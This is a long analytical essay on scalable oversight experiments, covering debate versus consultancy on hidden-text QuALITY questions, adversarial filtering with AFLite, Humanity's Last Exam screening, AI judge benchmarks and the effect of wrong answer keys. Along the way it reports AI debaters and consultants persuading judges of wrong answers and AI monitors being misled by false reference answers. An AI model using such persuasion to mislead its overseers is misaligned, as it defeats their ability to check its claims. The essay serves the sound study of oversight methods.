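Their human judges scored 88% with debate and 60% unaided. If experts would score 89%, debate recovers 97% of the gap between unaided judges and experts. If experts would score 93%, it recovers 85%, and if they would score 96%, it recovers 78%. An experimenter who treated the 100% from the filter data as the expert score would report 70%.

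For model judges, Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by giving GPT-4-Turbo the full stories as well. It scored 92.5% with the story, while the best model judge scored about 76% with debate and 48% unaided. On a larger set of 400 questions, debate closed about 60% of the gap between unaided accuracy and accuracy with the story.

### Debates about stories the judge cannot read

In the first debate experiments on QuALITY, one- or two-turn debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, according to Kenton and colleagues.

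Michael and colleagues found that judges scored 84% across 154 human debates and 74% across 96 human consultancies, a significant difference (p = .04). Human consultants arguing for a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate's advantage disappeared, and judges scored 78% after debates and 80% after consultancies.

Khan and colleagues got a positive result with AI debaters in 2024. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another copy of the model rated most persuasive. In the final test, 21 people made 953 judgments about 47 questions and scored 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy. Model judges gained more from debate, scoring 76% with debate and 54% with consultancy.

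The filter is still in use. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) used hard QuALITY questions to compare debating strategies selected for persuading the judge with strategies selected for helping the judge find the truth. The strategies selected for persuasion lost less accuracy on new questions, but those questions came from the same hard subset, so the result doesn't show how either kind of strategy would do on ordinary questions.

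### Which comparisons survive the filter

The filter used answers from people who judged neither debate nor consultancy, so luck in those answers doesn't favour either protocol. If both protocols are tested on the same questions, the difference between their results is a fair estimate for those questions. Khan and colleagues came close to this design by collecting about the same number of judgments on each question under every protocol. With only 47 questions, the result could still depend on which ones were in the test, but debate also beat consultancy in every earlier batch in which they tried both.

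The comparison by Michael and colleagues is less well matched. They began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed consultancy only in June, and the mix of participants changed in between. They checked their result with partial statistical controls. Both studies also compared debate with forced consultancy, which is easy to beat.

The size of the 28-point gain over unaided judges in the study by Khan and colleagues is less certain than that of the 10-point gain over consultancy. The unaided 60% came from a separate batch of 24 questions, collected after the main test. All the batches passed the same filter, but they could still differ in difficulty. If unaided accuracy typically varies by 25 points from question to question, the average for 24 questions has a margin of error of about ten points, which is too small to account for the whole gain.

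Neither study shows how much debate would help on ordinary questions. When judges can't see the story, the filter probably makes debate look less useful than it would be on other questions. These judges have to guess on easy and hard questions alike, so there is room for improvement on both, but a single quotation can often settle an easy question. That is why Michael and colleagues left out questions that needed only a sentence or two of context. If judges could read the stories, debate would add little on easy questions, where the majority of three careful readers was already right 97% of the time.

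Requiring all careful readers to be right may have the opposite effect, because it removes questions on which informed people disagree. Under Beta(8,1), it would remove 27% of the hard questions with three readers and 38% with five. Most of those would be good questions, since a new careful reader would still answer more than 80% of them correctly. But they may be harder to settle by debate. Khan and colleagues reviewed the debates that their judges got wrong. The right answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of these debates and only implicit in the story in 14%. Such cases are probably more common among the questions that the filter removed.

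An overseer could not apply this filter in practice, because it takes several experts to find out whether experts agree. An organisation that uses debate because it has no experts will also face the questions on which experts would have disagreed.

### Knowing the answer or trusting the assistant

Bowman and colleagues drew questions at random instead of selecting hard ones. They used 100 for each condition, from QuALITY and from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. Participants answered with and without a chatbot's help, and had five minutes for each QuALITY question, which was too little time to read the whole story. The last row of the table is calculated, as explained below, and the other rows are measured scores.

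| | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Chatbot with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Answer if you know, otherwise trust the chatbot | 75.6% | 72.0% |

People using the chatbot did better than people alone or the chatbot alone, and the participants' notes describe sensible ways of checking it. For instance, they asked about each option separately or restarted the conversation to see whether the chatbot would contradict itself.

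But people could have done about as well without checking the chatbot's answers. Suppose participants working alone either know an answer or guess among the four options. To score 57.2% on MMLU, they must know about 43% of the answers. If they answered those questions themselves and accepted the chatbot's answers on the other 57%, where it is right 57.2% of the time, they would score 75.6%, close to their actual score of 75.4%.

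The same strategy gives 72.0% on QuALITY, about five points below the actual score. Participants could search the story for quotations to check the chatbot's claims, which may explain the difference.

This calculation assumes that the chatbot does equally well on the questions people know and the ones they don't. If it does worse on the ones they don't know, simply deferring to it would give people a lower score, and they would have to do some checking to reach 75.4%.

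Recchia and colleagues found further evidence for this explanation in the conversation records. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a second set of data from the same experimenters, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If the gain came mainly from cross-examining the chatbot, we might expect longer conversations to produce more right answers. On QuALITY, the number of messages made no difference.

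The pattern could also arise because difficult questions lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. A better test would compare participants who answered the same question after conversations of different lengths. This is possible because every participant answered all the questions.

Selecting questions that the participants could not answer would have made the result easier to interpret. On those questions, people who trusted the chatbot would get the same score as the chatbot, so any improvement on its score would have to come from checking its answers. Questions that other people found hard are only a partial substitute, because a participant may still know the answer.

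Bowman and colleagues did exclude one of the five participants in each task, because that person scored far higher than the others without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). Including them would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%. Luck had little to do with these two scores, since each covered 100 questions and was at least 27 points above the others' average. But the exclusions limit the results to people who need the help and, as the researchers acknowledge, make it harder to see cases where the chatbot doesn't help.

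### Does hiding a text resemble a gap in ability?

In the QuALITY debates, the judge may be as intelligent as the debaters but hasn't read the story. Researchers use this setup to represent a future in which AI systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models may instead differ from their overseers in reasoning or other skills, and Michael and colleagues call this information gap a limited notion of an expertise gap.

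Hiding a text from the judge has practical advantages. A judge who knows nothing about the story has to rely on the debaters, and the experimenter can use the best available model as the judge. The debaters also have plenty of material to defend a wrong answer. On other benchmarks, Khan and colleagues found that models assigned to the wrong side often conceded, which makes the judge's task too easy.

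They had also tried debate without hidden texts, and it didn't work. GPT-4 debaters did not help the weaker model Claude 2 on tasks such as MMLU, and when GPT-4 was both debater and judge, debate lowered its accuracy on nearly all of ten benchmarks. They therefore recommended QuALITY for future research. Their reasons are sensible, but choosing a benchmark partly because debate works on it is also a form of selection, so positive results from that benchmark are weak evidence of how often debate will help elsewhere.

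A judge can check quotations from a hidden text without any expertise, but might see every line of a long mathematical proof and still not know which debater was right. In both studies, software marked the quotations that really appeared in the story. Without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge could not tell. Khan and colleagues found that model judges became less accurate when given only the arguments and more accurate when given only the quotations.

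Missing information and missing ability also need different remedies. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes an experiment in which three AI judges looked for errors in written answers, with and without the source material. Even the most capable judge could not make up for the missing source. Without it, the judges marked 73% to 80% of the text of an error-free answer as wrong, compared with 25% to 57% with it. The judges were fairly similar in ability, so a much stronger one might do better, but no judge can recover a fact that is neither in the answer nor in anything else it has seen.

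If the judge lacks only information, the simplest solution is to give the judge the text. Kenton and colleagues found that model judges that read the article did better than those that saw a debate about it. Debate is more useful when the material is too long for the judge to read. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges saw only 3.5% of the story on average, so a similar method might help someone check an AI system's claims about thousands of documents. Hiding the story from the judge simulates that situation well, because the person checking the claims lacks the time to read the documents rather than the intelligence to understand them.

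Hiding the article from a judge is a poor way to model one who has all the material but can't follow the reasoning. On questions with no hidden article, Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit from debate. Elasky and colleagues showed the judge the full answer to be checked, and debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The human judges in the study by Carro and colleagues had no verified quotations to rely on, because the debate wasn't about a hidden text. The debater, Claude Opus 4.5, just knew more about the topics than they did. The judges' accuracy after a debate was 57.6%, compared with 84% and 88% in the two QuALITY studies. The questions and debaters differed too much to attribute the whole gap to the missing quotations, but the high QuALITY scores don't show how well people can judge debates when they have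 no text to check the claims against.

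## Filtering with one model and testing another

Recruiting people to try every question is slow, so many test builders use a model instead. In adversarial filtering, they run a model on the question pool and keep the questions it gets wrong. If the same model later serves as the judge, its scores regress to the mean, as they do after any filter on judge failure. But adversarial filtering can mislead even when each model's answer to a question never changes, because models have different weak spots and the filter selects for those of the filtering model.

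### Two equally good models

Suppose Models A and B each get 800 of 1,000 questions right. Both are right on 700 questions and both are wrong on 100, so each model is right on 100 questions that the other gets wrong.

If an experimenter uses A as the judge and keeps only the 200 questions A gets wrong, B will be right on half of them. A protocol in which A adopts B's answer will then seem to raise accuracy from 0% to 50%. On the full pool, the same protocol doesn't change accuracy, because it corrects 100 of A's mistakes but also replaces A's right answers with wrong ones on 100 questions that the filter removed.

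| Questions kept | Number | A alone | A adopting B's answer | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Those A gets wrong | 200 | 0% | 50% | +50 points |
| Those B gets wrong | 200 | 50% | 0% | −50 points |
| Those A or B gets wrong | 300 | 33% | 33% | 0 points |
| Those a third model, C, gets wrong | 200 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

(The last row assumes that C is also 80% accurate and shares 100 mistakes with each of the others.)

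Rerunning A to get a new baseline doesn't help here, because A would fail the same 200 questions again. The 50-point gain is real on those questions, but it doesn't show whether B is a better model than A.

How hard the filtered set is for another model depends on how many mistakes that model shares with the filter model:

score on the kept questions = 1 − (share of the pool both models get wrong) / (share the filter model gets wrong)

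A model closely related to A that is also 80% accurate but shares 160 of A's 200 mistakes would score 20% on the set. An equally accurate model whose errors were independent of A's would share about 40 of them and score about 80%. The 100 shared mistakes in the example correspond to a correlation of 0.375 between the two models' errors, close to the average of 0.39 that Kohli measured among nine model judges.

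### How AFLite works

The best-known procedure of this kind is AFLite, short for Lightweight Adversarial Filtering. It first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), which used it to build a test of common sense. It removes questions in rounds:

1. The experimenter trains a strong language model on a small part of the data and then discards that part. For *WinoGrande*, this was 6,000 of about 53,000 questions.
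2. The trained model converts each remaining question into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The embeddings stay the same from then on.
3. The experimenter splits the questions at random, trains a simple classifier to predict the answers in one part from the embeddings, and tests it on the other part. This happens many times with different splits, typically 64.
4. Each question gets a predictability score, which is the share of the predictions about it that were right. Only predictions from classifiers that had not trained on the question count.
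5. The experimenter removes the most predictable questions, up to a fixed number per round, as long as their scores reach a threshold such as 75%.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until too few questions reach the threshold or the set has shrunk to a chosen size.

Because each score averages many predictions, luck matters less than in a filter based on one run. But all the classifiers use the same model's embeddings, so the filter still keeps the questions that model handles badly.

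In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) applied AFLite to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels that Kohli's judges used (follows, contradicts or neither). They filtered it with three models in turn: ESIM, already old at the time, and the newer BERT and RoBERTa.

| Filter model | RoBERTa's accuracy | BERT's accuracy | Human accuracy |
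|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| ESIM | 78.9% | 74.7% | 82.3% |
| BERT | 71.4% | 61.8% | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 62.6% | 57.0% | 77.8% |

RoBERTa led BERT by 1.3 points on the full set, by 9.6 points when BERT was the filter, and by 5.6 points when RoBERTa was the filter. These scores don't isolate the effect of filtering the test questions, because Le Bras and colleagues also filtered the training data.

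The comparison with people changed even more. RoBERTa scored 4.5 points higher than people on the full set but 15.2 points lower on the set filtered with RoBERTa. In an oversight experiment on that filtered set, the model would look much weaker than its human judges, even though it had beaten people on ordinary questions.

### Eighteen filters and eighteen test takers

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered only the test questions, not the tested models' training data. They used 18 models, ranging from a weak MiniBERTa through versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, XLM-R, BART and ELECTRA to several versions of DeBERTa, which were then among the best available. Each model served in turn as the AFLite filter, and they tested all 18 on the resulting questions. The models are long obsolete, but testing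 every combination of filter and tested model shows the filter's effect unusually clearly.

The tests came from four datasets: SNLI, its more varied successor MNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. Stronger filters generally lowered all the models' scores. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but no model scored above 45% after the strongest DeBERTa had filtered it.

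The rankings changed with the filter, most of all on MNLI and SNLI. A model usually dropped several places, and never rose, when the filter was built on the same pretrained model as it was. The weakest models didn't drop because they were already at the bottom.

With the strongest filters, scores on MNLI and SNLI fell between 35% and 45%, where guessing would give about 33%. Phang and colleagues point out that a few questions can then move a model up or down several places. The narrow range can't be the whole explanation, because scores on the full SNLI set already spanned only six points when the weakest model was excluded. The filtered sets were also much smaller, since most filters removed over half the questions in the first round alone. In addition, models that score close to guessing differ largely by luck.

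The rankings were more stable on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where most models still scored far above chance. Stronger models tended to stay near the top there, although the exact order depended on the filter.

The filters also favoured questions that people disagreed about. Annotator agreement averaged 88.5% on the full MNLI set but 73.2% on the questions the strongest filter kept. A model's rank on such a set may depend on labels that careful people would dispute.

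Phang and colleagues also tested models on ANLI, a dataset of questions that people wrote while trying to make a particular model fail. In the second and third rounds of writing, that model was RoBERTa-Large. On the questions from those rounds, most other models scored about as well as guessing. RoBERTa-Large scored markedly worse than guessing, so its score mainly reflects how the questions were chosen.

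### Questions that defeated the frontier models of 2024

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) combines both methods, since specialists wrote the questions and a panel of models screened them. Questions with images went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. A question that asked for an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. About 13,000 questions passed, from more than 70,000 attempts, and the organisers published 2,500 after expert review.

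The table combines the scores Phan and colleagues reported with later scores from the version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

| Model | Part of the screening? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
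| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (text only) | No | 13.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | No, released later | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No, released later | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 | No, released later | 25.3% |

Phan and colleagues say the low scores are partly by design. They attribute the screening models' few right answers to randomness in how models respond, and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. The rebound was small because most questions were kept only if four or six models all answered them incorrectly.

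The screening models' scores aren't clearly different from those of other models of their time. Grok 2, which wasn't used for screening, scored about the same as GPT-4o, one of the screening models. One possible explanation is that models share many errors, so if models from three companies get a question wrong, a fourth company's model usually does too. Another is that Grok 2 was a weaker model. There is no way to tell without scores on the rejected questions.

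On text questions, o3-mini beat o1 by 5.6 points, and most of that lead probably reflects real skill at mathematics and physics rather than a handicap from using o1 to screen the questions. The lead came from mathematics (18.6% against 7.4%) and physics (15.3% against 6.9%). In the other subjects the two models were close, and o1 was often ahead. Screening should have lowered o1's scores more evenly across subjects.

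Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 scored far higher than earlier models from the same companies, so any disadvantage from being related to a screening model did not last. However, their developers could have seen the published questions.

The screening still matters for oversight experiments that use questions from this benchmark. When Jiang and colleagues used them with GPT-4o as one of the experts, disagreement resolution got its worst result. It did much better on the benchmark with the other pair of experts, neither of which had been used in the screening. The screening may have kept questions to which GPT-4o gives wrong but convincing answers, though the two pairs differed in other ways too.

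### Two hard sets for AI judges

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) offers a direct comparison between filtering on failure and making questions harder in another way. The researchers took 2,092 questions from existing tests and paired a sound answer to each with one containing a single planted error. Seven AI judges had to pick the better answer, and most scored above 90% on most measures. To separate the judges more clearly, the researchers built two harder sets.

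The first, Hard-Empirical, contains the 245 questions that at least one of the seven judges got wrong. Li and colleagues recognised that this selection was circular, because it relied on the judges they wanted to test. They therefore built a second set, Hard-Constructed, without looking at the judges' errors. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro add a minor flaw to the sound answer and one or two true statements to the flawed one. It succeeded on 139 of about 288 attempts.

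The table shows how often each judge picked the better answer both when it came first and when it came second.

| Judge | All questions | Hard-Empirical | Hard-Constructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.3% | 86.0% | 71.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.6% | 73.4% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.0% | 62.3% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.5% | 63.4% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 25.2% | 51.1% |
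| Llama-3.3-70B | 71.3% | 34.7% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.0% | 14.8% | 38.8% |

The ranking is similar on the two hard sets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first on both, and Llama, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini take the last three places in the same order. The main change is that Claude Haiku 4.5 falls from second to fourth, behind the two Gemini models.

The gaps between judges changed much more. Filtering on failure lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by only 9 points but GPT-4o's by 48, while every judge scored between 13 and 28 points lower on Hard-Constructed than on the full set. A protocol in which GPT-4o-mini just copied Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdict would seem to add 71 points to GPT-4o-mini's score on Hard-Empirical, compared with 34 on the full set and 32 on Hard-Constructed.

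Simple arithmetic explains why the order survived while the gaps grew. When a set contains every question that any of the tested judges got wrong, each judge's score in the filter run is

score on the kept questions = 1 − (judge's error rate in the pool) / (share of the pool kept)

The judges therefore stay in the same order, and filtering divides every gap between their scores by the share of the pool it keeps. Hard-Empirical keeps 11.7% of the pool, so a one-point gap becomes about 8.5 points. The gaps in the table grew by less because the filter used only one run, in which the sound answer always came first, while the scores also cover the reverse order and reworded versions of the answers.

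This protection covers only the judges used in the filter. In the example with Models A and B, both score 33% on the 300 questions that either gets wrong. Suppose that all three models share 60 of the 100 mistakes they could have in common. Then 60 of Model C's 200 mistakes would fall outside the set, and it would score 53% on the set, although it is no better than the others on the full pool. A new judge tested on Hard-Empirical would have the same kind of advantage.

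The filter also changed the mix of errors in the set. Fabricated facts make up a quarter of the full set and 28% of Hard-Constructed, but 62% of Hard-Empirical. GPT-4o-mini was especially bad at spotting them.

Hard-Constructed is also an imperfect measure. The judges in second to fourth place are within four points of each other, or about five questions out of 139, so Claude Haiku 4.5's fall could be luck. The set lacks the reworded and padded answers that count towards the full-set scores, which may explain why Llama lost so little. Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have produced pairs that suit Gemini judges. Li and colleagues found no such advantage for GPT-4o, which wrote the original flawed answers, but that doesn't rule out an advantage for Gemini judges.

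Results for a single type of error are even less stable. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the best of the seven models at noticing a missing qualification on Hard-Empirical (70.5%) and the worst on Hard-Constructed (33.3%), but these figures come from only 39 and 30 questions, respectively.

### When adversarial filtering is useful

Despite these problems, test builders have a good reason to filter against models. When Phan and colleagues began building Humanity's Last Exam, the best models already scored over 90% on MMLU, which left little room to measure improvement. The new exam left more room, and scores on it rose from under 3% for GPT-4o to 25% for GPT-5. Its organisers also plan a regularly updated version that stays informative as models improve.

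Filtering can also remove questions that contain clues to the answer. RoBERTa scored 72% on SNLI when given only the second sentence of each pair, which should not be enough to answer. After AFLite filtered the data, it scored 48.5%. Le Bras and colleagues also found that training on filtered data helped RoBERTa with some trick questions from another test. It got 46% of one type right, compared with 28% after training on the full dataset, which was three times as large. Such clues are a particular problem in oversight experiments, because a judge who can recognise the right answer by its style doesn't need to follow the debate.

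These benefits don't require the filter model to take the test. Phang and colleagues advise against using the filter model's score to measure how hard a set is, and recommend testing a wide range of other models. The surviving questions must also have answers that informed people accept. For differences between models to be meaningful, there must be enough questions left, and scores must be far enough above guessing.

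In an oversight experiment, the safest filter is a third model that is equally related to the judge and the overseen model. In the example, Model C met that condition, and filtering with it left A and B tied at 50%, with plenty of room for a protocol to help. With real models, the experimenter can check for bias from the filter by running the judge and the overseen model on a random sample of the unfiltered pool. If they tie there but one leads by 30 points on the filtered set, the lead comes from the filter.

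## Wrong answer keys among the questions that survive

A model's answer can differ from the answer key because the model is wrong or because the key is wrong. A filter that keeps the questions a model fails keeps both kinds. A good model fails few questions with correct keys but nearly all of those with wrong keys, so wrong keys are much more common among the questions it fails than in the original pool.

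### How failures collect wrong keys

Suppose that 2% of the answer keys in a pool of 10,000 questions are wrong. A model gets 90% of the correctly keyed questions right and gives the recorded wrong answer on 5% of the rest. It will fail 980 of the 9,800 correctly keyed questions and 190 of the 200 with wrong keys. Questions with wrong keys then make up 16% of its 1,170 failures, eight times their share of the pool.

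Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

share of failures with wrong keys = w(1 − m) / [w(1 − m) + (1 − w)(1 − a)]

Here *w* is the share of wrong keys in the pool, *m* is the chance that the model's answer matches a wrong key, and *a* is the model's accuracy on sound questions.

The problem grows as models improve. A model that gets 98% of the sound questions right fails only 196 of them, but it still fails the same 190 questions with wrong keys, which make up 49% of its failures. At 99.5% accuracy on the sound questions, wrong keys account for almost 80% of failures.

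Requiring more failures also increases the share of wrong answer keys. If an experimenter keeps only the questions that two 90%-accurate models both fail, and the models' errors are as correlated as those of the judges Kohli studied, about 30% of the surviving questions have wrong keys. Requiring repeated failures reduces regression to the mean, but it also removes sound questions much faster than those with wrong keys.

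Keeping only the questions that a weak judge gets wrong does less harm. On two-option questions, a judge who is right 60% of the time will match a wrong key 40% of the time, and the filter raises the share of wrong keys only from 2% to 3%. A judge who guesses at random doesn't raise it.

Jiang and colleagues kept a question only if exactly one of two experts matched the key. This filter can even remove questions with wrong keys, because when both experts find the true answer to such a question, neither matches the key and the filter drops it. With two independent models like the 90%-accurate one above, the share of wrong keys would fall from 2% to about 1%.

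Ambiguous questions are overrepresented among the failures for the same reason. If two answers are equally defensible and the key lists only one, even a perfect model will be marked wrong about half the time.

### Questions that every model fails

*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,250 image questions from 18 benchmarks. Twelve models from five companies all failed the same 695 questions, and manual checks found that 27.8% of these were defective. Some had wrong answer keys and some were ambiguous. On others, the scoring software could mark a right answer wrong, for example because the model had rounded a number differently.

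Yuan and colleagues then removed the questions that models could answer without the image or that nearly all models got right. They confirmed defects in 1,569 (18%) of the remaining 8,831 questions, or 6.7% of the original pool. Defects were therefore at most about four times as common among the questions that every model failed as in the original pool. Most of the questions that every model failed had no confirmed defect, and an experimenter who discarded them all would lose many sound, difficult questions.

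Land and Bikel (2026) got a more extreme result in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. They ran 114 models on 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks test either judging which of several answers is best or school mathematics. All the text-generating models disagreed with the key on the same 27 questions. Land and Bikel read all 27 and found that 22 had wrong keys and five had no single best answer.

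The formula helps explain why the two results differ so much. Many of the image questions had no defect but were hard enough that all 12 models failed them. Far fewer of the questions in the larger audit were that hard, so when more than a hundred models failed one, it was much stronger evidence that the key was wrong.

### Looking for keys that stronger models reject

Most wrong keys don't defeat every model, so Land and Bikel looked at how agreement with the key changes with ability. They used item response theory, which estimates the models' ability and the questions' difficulty together. For each question, they fitted one curve in which the chance of matching the key rises to 100% for the strongest models, and another in which it falls to zero. They then calculated

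mislabel score = fit of the falling curve − fit of the rising curve

where fit is the average log-likelihood of the models' responses. A positive score means that stronger models are more likely to reject the key.

Of the 874 questions the method flagged, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the questions it didn't flag. Among the 200 highest-scoring questions, leaving out those with no single best answer, 95% had wrong keys. One flagged question asks how many apples two people eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The key is 150, and the right answer, 240, isn't among the options.

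These hit rates depend on reference labels from GPT-5.4, which read other models' arguments for and against each key. GPT-5.4 may make the same mistakes as the strong models whose disagreement flagged the questions. However, Land and Bikel checked the questions with higher scores by hand, and removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models barely changed the ranking. The method also needs many models. With 15 instead of 114, the hit rate among the top 100 questions fell from 98% to 85%.

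A question with a positive score can still have a correct key. On GPQA Diamond, the method flagged six of 165 questions. Land and Bikel lacked the expertise to check these keys and assumed they were right. They suggest that weaker models guessed while stronger ones converged on the same tempting wrong option. Someone who knows the subject has to check the key, because a shared error and a wrong key can produce the same pattern of answers.

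Making questions harder can create wrong answer keys. RM-Bench, one of the seven benchmarks, tests whether judges prefer a well-presented answer with a planted error to a plain correct one. In the hard version, the supposedly better answer is very short and the flawed one is long and formatted. Land and Bikel's method flagged 32% of the hard chat questions, compared with 15% of the easy ones. In one hard question, the user asks for a program that finds the elements common to two lists. The answer marked as better only restates the request in a sentence, while the one marked as worse contains working code.

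A model's chance of matching a wrong key, *m*, can be well above 5%. On questions about which answer people would prefer, the model Skywork-Reward V2 agreed with 78% of the flagged keys, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the benchmarks' labels. If an experimenter kept only the questions that such a model failed, fewer wrong keys would survive, but only because the model had learned them.

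### How much of the remaining failure is real

Once models score around 95% on a benchmark, researchers often attribute the remaining failures to bad questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on samples from 15 older benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They ran several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete.

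Of 300 school arithmetic problems sampled from the SVAMP benchmark, 27 were removed and three more had their answer keys corrected. Of 600 sampled questions about photographs, 352 were removed. On most of the 15 benchmarks, more than half of the models' failures came from bad questions.

Real failures remained, though. One question describes someone who stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most of the models, including o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. An experimenter who dismissed all the remaining failures as noise would discard the simple mistakes that an overseer most needs to catch.

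### Error rates in the hard sets that experiments use

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) prepared five datasets for oversight research, two of which show how much the filter matters. In GPQA Diamond, which includes only questions that both original experts answered correctly, they marked seven of 198 questions (3.5%) as unreliable because their own experts disagreed with the question writers.

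The other dataset contains 319 medical exam questions. Recchia and colleagues chose 80% of them because GPT-4 had answered them wrong. Two clinicians answered each question, with internet access, and took a median of 29 minutes. On 97 of the questions (30%), neither clinician chose the answer in the key. The researchers don't claim that all 97 keys are wrong. The questions may just be hard, and most of the clinicians trained in Britain while the exam follows American practice. But an experimenter who used the whole set would score judges against a doubtful key on almost a third of the questions.

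Humanity's Last Exam also selected for questions that models got wrong. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. A question with a wrong key would nearly always get past the screening models. If only 5% of the roughly 70,000 submission attempts had wrong keys, those would make up about a quarter of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers.

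The reviewers could not easily remove wrong answer keys. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. The 29 percent figure comes from FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature and compared the answers with published research.

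*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited all 2,500 public questions, finding 668 sound as released, repairing 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Some repairs changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, so not all 1,143 repaired questions had wrong answer keys.

The models' results give a better idea of how many faults mattered. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the text questions rose from 33.4% to 43.3% after the repairs. On the ones whose wording or key had changed, it rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions made up about 26% of the text questions and about a third of GPT-5.2's original failures. Their share of the failures was only slightly higher because GPT-5.2 also failed most of the sound questions. A stronger model's failures would contain a larger share of faulty questions.

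Zhai and colleagues used both models and experts to check the answer keys and suggest repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but if they sometimes accepted a tempting wrong answer that several models shared, the reported gains are too large.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) checked a smaller set more closely for an oversight experiment. Of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. The reference answer to one, about metal fatigue, assumes a maximum of ten million load cycles, but one million is equally standard.

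### What wrong keys do to an oversight experiment

In a debate experiment, the answer key determines which debater is labeled "honest". If the key is wrong, the experimenter assigns the false answer to the honest debater and the true one to the opponent. The judge is then marked wrong for following the better argument and right for falling for the false answer.

Suppose a protocol raises judges' true accuracy on two-option questions from 60% to 80%, and the answer key swaps the right and wrong options on 15% of the questions.

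| | Score without the protocol | Score with the protocol | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound questions (85%) | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
| Questions with wrong keys (15%) | 40% | 20% | −20 points |
| All questions | 57% | 71% | +14 points |

The measured effect is 14 points instead of 20, and an experiment would need more than twice as many judgments to detect it. If judges do equally well on both groups of questions, then

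measured effect = (1 − 2w) × true effect

where *w* is now the share of wrong keys in the test. With 2% wrong keys, as in the unfiltered pool, the measured effect would have been 19.2 points. With 49%, the share among the failures of the 98%-accurate model, it would be less than half a point.

Wrong keys can also reverse a comparison between protocols. A wrong key that both the question's writer and its reviewers missed probably reflects a tempting mistake, and a good protocol should help judges recognize it. Suppose judges using Protocol C find the true answer to 80% of the questions with sound keys and 50% of those with wrong keys, while judges using Protocol D find it for 82% and 90%, respectively. If 15% of the keys are wrong, true accuracy is 75.5% with Protocol C and 83.2% with Protocol D. Scored by the key, Protocol C still gets 75.5%, but Protocol D gets 71.2%.

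Wrong keys can also make a perfect judge look too trusting in experiments that fix the share of errors. Suppose an experimenter fills half of a test with the 90%-accurate model's failures and half with its successes. About 16% of the failures have wrong keys, but only about one in a thousand successes do. If the model was actually right on the failures with wrong keys, a perfect judge would accept those answers and appear to miss about 16% of the model's errors, while accepting almost every answer recorded as right. Balanced accuracy would not correct this bias.

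A wrong key does even more damage if the judge sees it. Yeadon and colleagues asked AI monitors to find errors in step-by-step physics solutions, sometimes showing them a reference answer described as known to be correct. They had corrected the faulty keys, but in one test they deliberately supplied false answers. When a false reference answer replaced the true one, the share of 50 sound solutions that monitors flagged as containing an error rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitors placed the supposed error in the middle of the reasoning.

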